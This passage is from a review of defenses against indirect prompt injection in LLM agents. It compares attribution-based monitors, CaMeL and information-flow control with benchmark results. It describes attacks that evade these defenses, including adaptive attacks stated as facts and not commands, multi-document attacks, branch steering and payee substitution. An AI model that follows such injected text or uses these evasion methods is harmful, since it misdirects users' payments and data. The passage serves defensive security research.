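| Qwen3-Max, AgentSentry | 0% | 82.5% | 80.4% | 4.1% |

The order was the same with GPT-3.5-turbo. CausalArmor's many needless interventions may occur because arguments often outweigh the choice of tool, as in the genuine payment, but the results don't break down the causes.

AgentSentry leads clearly here, but its own developers ran the comparison. CausalArmor and AttriGuard did much better in their own developers' tests, where almost no attacks succeeded. The difference may come from the agents, the attacks or the way Zhang, Xu and colleagues set up the rival systems. Wang, Gu and colleagues decided against such a comparison because official code for these systems wasn't available when they planned their experiments. They point out that reimplementing the systems would have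 required many choices about thresholds, helper models and how to divide the context. An independent group would need to run all five systems with their developers' settings.

AgentSentry's overhead is similar to AttriGuard's. With Qwen3-Max, it increased the time for a harmless task from 17 to 38 seconds and used 2.5 times as many tokens. On attacked tasks, the undefended agent took 26 seconds, compared with 50 for AgentSentry and 53 for AttriGuard.

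### What attribution contributes

Each of these systems also uses a language model to judge or clean text, and that model could account for most of the protection. Wang, Zou and colleagues tested this by giving their monitor the whole context instead of the selected windows. The results hardly changed on AgentDojo, where attack success stayed at or below 1% and the agent completed 70% of harmless tasks instead of 71%. Attribution helped more on some collections of long documents. It lowered the success of simple attacks from 10% to 3% in a code-completion task, but with government reports the rate was 6% with or without it.

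In AgentSentry, attribution mainly prevents needless interventions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried cutting the suspicious words whenever the probe reported any, without checking whether those words affected the agent's next call. About as many attacks succeeded as with the check, but the system intervened in 21 of 36 harmless tasks instead of 6. AttriGuard's experiment with rewritten outputs fits this pattern. Rewriting everything stopped the attacks, and comparing two runs preserved useful work.

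ActGuard is a partial exception. Without the probability-based scores, the attack success rate rose from 3.0% to 8.5%, and the task completion rate fell from 52.5% to 43.0%, probably because too many irrelevant passages make verification harder.

For most of these systems, tracing a tool call to its causes is more useful for deciding when to intervene than for recognizing an injection. Choosing when to intervene is still valuable, because a defense that interrupts half of all harmless tasks is hard to use. But much of the security then depends on a language model's ability to recognize a command.

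### Attacks that leave little to trace

Zhang, Xu and colleagues built 96 longer attacks, which spread their influence over 3 to 24 documents or other items or take effect only after a delay. AgentSentry failed to stop 11 of them, CausalArmor 37 and AttriGuard 71. In half of these attacks, an injection makes the agent collect too much information before it sends an email that the user asked for to the right person. Testing only the final call reveals little, because the user did request that email. AgentSentry therefore also tracks how its scores change over three successive tool returns. This tracking reduced the number of successful attacks among these 48 from 43 to 7.

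Attackers can also adapt to a defense. He, Zhu and colleagues gave an automated attacker a description of the defense, feedback on which calls it had blocked, and up to 200 attempts at each of 61 AgentDojo cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases against AttriGuard and in 30 to 82% against three other defenses. All of its successes against AttriGuard had the same goal, to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker did this by mentioning that the site had more information, without ordering the agent to visit it.

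AgentSentry failed in a similar way against adapted attacks. Of 19 attacks that worked on the undefended agent, two got past AgentSentry, and both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. Neither contained a command that the probe could find and cut. The agent used the attacker's text as it would use the account number on a genuine invoice.

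## When may untrusted text legitimately decide what an agent does?

An agent that pays an invoice has to take the amount from the email, so a large effect of the email on the payment can simply mean that the agent is working properly. Some users delegate more than that. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sort the user requests in AgentDojo by how much they leave to outside text:

| Request | Who chooses the action | Who supplies the details |
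|---|---|---|
| Change my address to the one given here | User | User |
| Pay the bill in this file | User | File |
| Do all the tasks on my to-do list | List | List |

With the to-do list, the user has asked the agent to let a document choose its actions. Such requests are also the riskiest. AgentDojo's standard attack against GPT-4o-mini with no defense succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the more precise kinds of request. AgentDojo has few such open-ended tasks, so the exact figure is uncertain, but Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern.

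Influence therefore doesn't establish hijacking. That depends on what the user authorized, which an attribution score doesn't measure.

### Moving an account number

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) tested how much this matters. Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice. In one version, the request includes Alice's account number, while in the other the agent has to look it up with a banking tool. The transfer and the user's permission are the same in both.

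They built 24 such pairs, six each for sending money, sending an email, adding someone to Slack and adding someone to a calendar event. For each pair they also made an unauthorized call, which used the same tool but replaced Alice with Mallory. They scored the calls as CausalArmor does, subtracting the effect of the tool output from that of the user's request, so a call with a lower score looks more like an attack. CausalArmor's code wasn't available, so they rebuilt the score from its published description.

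| Result | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where moving the value made the call look more like an attack | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average change from moving the value | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Average change from making the call unauthorized | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Pairs where moving the value changed "allow" to "flag" at the default threshold | 20 | 18 |
| Unauthorized calls caught at a threshold that flags no authorized ones | 25% | 37.5% |

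The score contains information about attacks, but on average the harmless change moved it about twice as far as the loss of authorization did. The harmless change didn't have the larger effect in every pair, and with Gemma it did in only 14 of 24.

Removing the text that contains the account number makes the call much less probable, as with the invented ten-token payment in the previous section, so a shift in this direction is almost unavoidable. Ahad and colleagues traced more than 96% of the shift to the value they had moved.

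Kim and colleagues found that the user's request usually has the larger effect on harmless actions in AgentDojo, but that may depend on which tasks are counted. In a small sample of 29 decisions from harmless benchmark tasks, Ahad and colleagues found that the request had the larger effect in 75% of the relevant cases when the user had supplied the value, but in only 16.7% when the agent had to find it.

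They also tested two defenses that add a language model's judgment to attribution. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher's monitor flagged 4 of 24 authorized calls and 21 of 24 unauthorized ones. When the text contained an instruction that conflicted with the user's request, the monitor flagged every call, authorized or not.

AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorized calls and 36.3% of unauthorized ones, a difference within the margin of error. Its judge blocked 85% of the unauthorized calls that reached it and 66% of the authorized ones. But AttriGuard automatically allows any call that the agent repeats exactly after the system rewrites the tool outputs. This rule let through 138 of 240 unauthorized calls and only 70 of 240 authorized ones.

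AttriGuard did better when agents could continue after a block. On 14 tasks with a conflicting instruction, the share of runs with the unauthorized outcome fell from 24.3% to 2.9%. The agent went on to do what the user wanted after 12 of 13 blocked unauthorized calls, but it never recovered when AttriGuard blocked an authorized call, which happened nine times. The tested version also had a flaw that let 18 of 168 sensitive calls run unchecked just after an intervention.

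Ahad and colleagues conclude that a defense can use influence as evidence but should check authorization separately. They don't propose a system for doing this. The hard part is working out what a short request like "pay the bill" authorizes.

### The same tool with a different payee

One simple rule would treat the choice of tool as control and the arguments as content. The user's request would have to determine the tool, but the email could fill in the arguments. This works well in the running example, where the email could supply an account number but not start a file transfer.

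A check on tool names fails if the attacker leaves the tool alone and changes the payee. The agent still calls the payment tool, as the user asked, but the money goes to the wrong person. An experiment by Ahad and colleagues shows that such a check can also miss changes when there is no attack. They had models regenerate single decisions in recorded runs and then replayed the rest of the run. In 23 of 78 cases, the new action had a different immediate effect even though the task as a whole still passed. In 22 of those 23, the model had called the intended tool.

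Tool arguments also differ in how much they affect what an agent does. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) suggests that untrusted text may influence the body of an agent's message but not its recipient. The recipient is an argument, but it determines who gets the information, so it needs the same protection as the choice of tool.

An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen mostly clicks and types, so its choice of tool reveals almost nothing about what it is doing. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, point out that the same click action can log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on the coordinates. The coordinates are formally an argument, but they determine what the action does, much as the choice of tool does for other agents.

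### Writing the program before reading the email

Instead of estimating the email's influence after the fact, a designer can limit it in advance. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with two language models. Foerster and colleagues and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe the procedure:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
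2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from outside text, a quarantined model without access to tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

For the invoice, the program might look like this:

```
email   = read_email("Acme invoice")
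details = quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", email)
send_money(details.account, details.amount)
```

A planted instruction to send files can't add a line to this program. Foerster and colleagues call this property *control-flow integrity*, meaning the planner alone determines which functions run, in what order and under what conditions.

The account number is a separate problem, which they call *data-flow security*. If the email gets the quarantined model to return the attacker's account, the program pays the attacker unless a policy stops it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what CaMeL's tags can catch. A policy could accept only accounts from the user's contacts, but it would also block payment of a genuine invoice from a new supplier, and someone has to write such policies by hand.

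Data can also determine what an agent does through the conditions in its program. A program for a computer-using agent might include the step "if there is a cookie banner, close it". The agent may then click on an advertisement that imitates a cookie banner. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering* and note that the returned data "effectively becomes a control signal". In their experiments, comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model for confirmation didn't reliably prevent branch steering.

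CaMeL can't carry out a task whose actions are specified in untrusted text, such as a to-do list written by someone else, because the planner would have to read that text before it could write the program.

How much usefulness is lost this way depends on the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss on AgentDojo as comparatively modest, although Ma and colleagues found that, of ten defenses, CaMeL reduced usefulness the most on four of five models. AgentDojo is also a favorable test, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require this, and each includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. CaMeL completed none of them, according to *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026).

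Planning ahead can still work in settings that seem to rule it out. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write programs for a computer-using agent without seeing the screen. To cover what might appear there, the programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this version of CaMeL kept 57% of the unrestricted agent's performance when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, and 28% when only the first attempt counted.

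### Labels on what the agent has read

Information-flow control is an older technique from computer security that attaches labels to data and restricts where the data can go. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which track how sensitive information is, from integrity labels, which track how trustworthy it is.

The simplest scheme puts a trust label on an agent's whole context. Once the agent reads one untrusted email, it becomes untrusted itself and can no longer take any action with serious consequences, such as paying an emailed invoice. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that such labels quickly become too restrictive.

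FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids some of this by storing untrusted text in variables. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents. Unlike CaMeL's planner, it chooses one step at a time and can open a variable if necessary, but opening one makes the planner's context untrusted.

FIDES also allows a narrow exception. Suppose the user asks the agent to check the latest emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. A quarantined model reads the emails and may output only "yes" or "no". The planner uses this answer to decide whether to create the event, so the untrusted text influences the choice of action by only one bit. The quarantined model could also choose from a short list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email.

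A one-bit limit makes it very hard to insert new instructions, but it doesn't limit the harm from the permitted choice, because a single bit can decide whether a large payment goes out. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their main experiments, since most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them.

With GPT-4o as the model, they counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES without policy checks, and none on either system with the checks on. The policies therefore provided the guarantee, while the variables made it less costly. These are the percentages of tasks the agents completed when there was no attack:

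| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Share of tasks whose steps depend on the data | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

FIDES fails many banking tasks by design. These tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. The low travel score is due more to the model, which handled variables badly. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

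The tasks in the last row of the table make up about a fifth of AgentDojo, far more than the 6 tasks that Li and colleagues counted. Costa and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a task depends on the data if no single sequence of calls and final response would work for all possible contents of the files and emails.

The confidentiality guarantee also has a gap. FIDES restricts direct copying of secret data, but anyone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the data behind its decisions. An observer can therefore read the sequence of tool calls as content, even though it is control for the agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that this kind of guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable.

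*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) loosens the separation by letting a model that has read untrusted text keep calling tools, as long as the labels permit each call. In its tests, every model resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks under both this system and CaMeL, even with the policies switched off. AgentDojo's standard attacks may therefore be too weak to show how much the policies add.

### Checking where each argument came from

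Agent-Sentry leaves the agent as it is and examines each proposed action. The agent has to report the source of every argument, for example the user's request, a trusted contact list or an email. The system then applies up to three checks:

1. A classifier compares the sequence of calls and the sources of the arguments with earlier runs. It allows the call, blocks it or passes it on.
2. A list of known values allows the call only if sensitive arguments, such as account numbers, appeared in earlier legitimate runs and also come from a trusted source this time.
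3. A language model judges whether the remaining calls fit the user's request.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the file contains a new account number. Neither the classifier nor the list can settle this case. The judge confirms that the user asked for the payment and checks whether the number comes from the bill itself or from a suspicious addition such as "use this account instead".

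When deciding whether to allow an agent's call, the source of a value can matter more than the value itself. In one of the agents' test environments, some users ask the agent to email Lily White, while an attacker tries to make it email her during an unrelated task. A list of permitted addresses alone must either include hers and let the attack through or exclude it and block legitimate emails. Agent-Sentry's list also includes her address, but during the attack the address comes from an untrusted source, so the call goes to the judge. The judge blocks it because the user never asked for an email.

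Sequeira and colleagues report that Agent-Sentry allows 95.1% of harmless runs and blocks 94.3% of successful attacks on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. But they tested the system on the same runs they fitted it to, so the table shows results on runs that Agent-Sentry hadn't seen. Progent is a defense that uses written rules to restrict tools and arguments.

| Defense | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked | Seconds per run |
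|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, rule-based classifier | 87.1% | 93.2% | 5.5 |
| Agent-Sentry, trained classifier | 69.1% | 91.2% | 4.3 |
| Progent | 93.7% | 88.4% | 4.3 |
| CaMeL | 31.0% | 99.3% | 26.6 |

The comparison may be unfair to CaMeL. Agent-Sentry judged recordings of runs, whereas CaMeL can't work from recordings and had to carry out the tasks itself.

Agent-Sentry also has trouble with delegation. On the developers' benchmark, where most users state at least one sensitive detail in the request, the version with the trained classifier allowed 96.4% of harmless runs. When the developers applied the system to AgentDojo and AgentDyn without refitting it, the rate fell to 64.4%. They partly blame requests that leave every sensitive detail to outside text, because the resulting calls look like injections. Provenance therefore has the same problem that Ahad and colleagues found with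 influence: it shows where a value came from, but not whether the user would accept it from that source.

The reported sources aren't fully reliable either, because the model that reports them may be under attack. Agent-Sentry checks whether a value appears in its reported source, which helps, but it still depends on the model's report.

### Detector, rule or evidence

Attribution detects attacks best when the user has specified everything. If the request contains the new address, an email that strongly affects the address change is suspicious. But if the user asked the agent to pay a bill or work through a list, the bill or list will normally have a strong influence, so a detector will either raise false alarms or miss attacks.

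Checking whether an action is authorized is the right approach, but a fixed rule can be too strict. CaMeL and FIDES can guarantee that an email won't add an action, but this makes them fail at tasks in which the email should add one. That may be a good trade for an agent with access to a company's bank account, but an agent that manages a shared to-do list would lose most of its usefulness.

The best-supported position is to judge an agent's action by whether each source was authorized to influence it as it did, and to use attribution as evidence of that influence. For the invoice, a policy could require the choice of payment tool to come from the user's request, let the email set the amount up to a limit, and ask for confirmation if the payee is new. Attribution would then establish which source set each part of the call. This evidence is exact in CaMeL for values the program passes along,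 because the interpreter tracks them, but it is only an estimate in an ordinary agent, where one model reads everything.

An estimate of which messages influenced a model's response can support a firm guarantee if the system then generates the response again from those messages alone. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that does this. The new response needs only the labels of the messages that the model read the second time. If the attribution wrongly left out something useful, the response may get worse, but the model can't follow instructions in text it no longer sees.

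No such method can recognize a good forgery. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that their judge won't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks just like a real one. With either invoice, the user asked for a payment and the email supplied the account, so the request, the tool, the influence and the provenance can all be the same. The difference is who owns the account, and the agent has to learn that from another source, such as earlier payments, the supplier or the user. Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of confirmation requests, so it makes sense to ask the user only when a mistake would be serious and the agent has no trusted record to check, as with a first payment to a new account.
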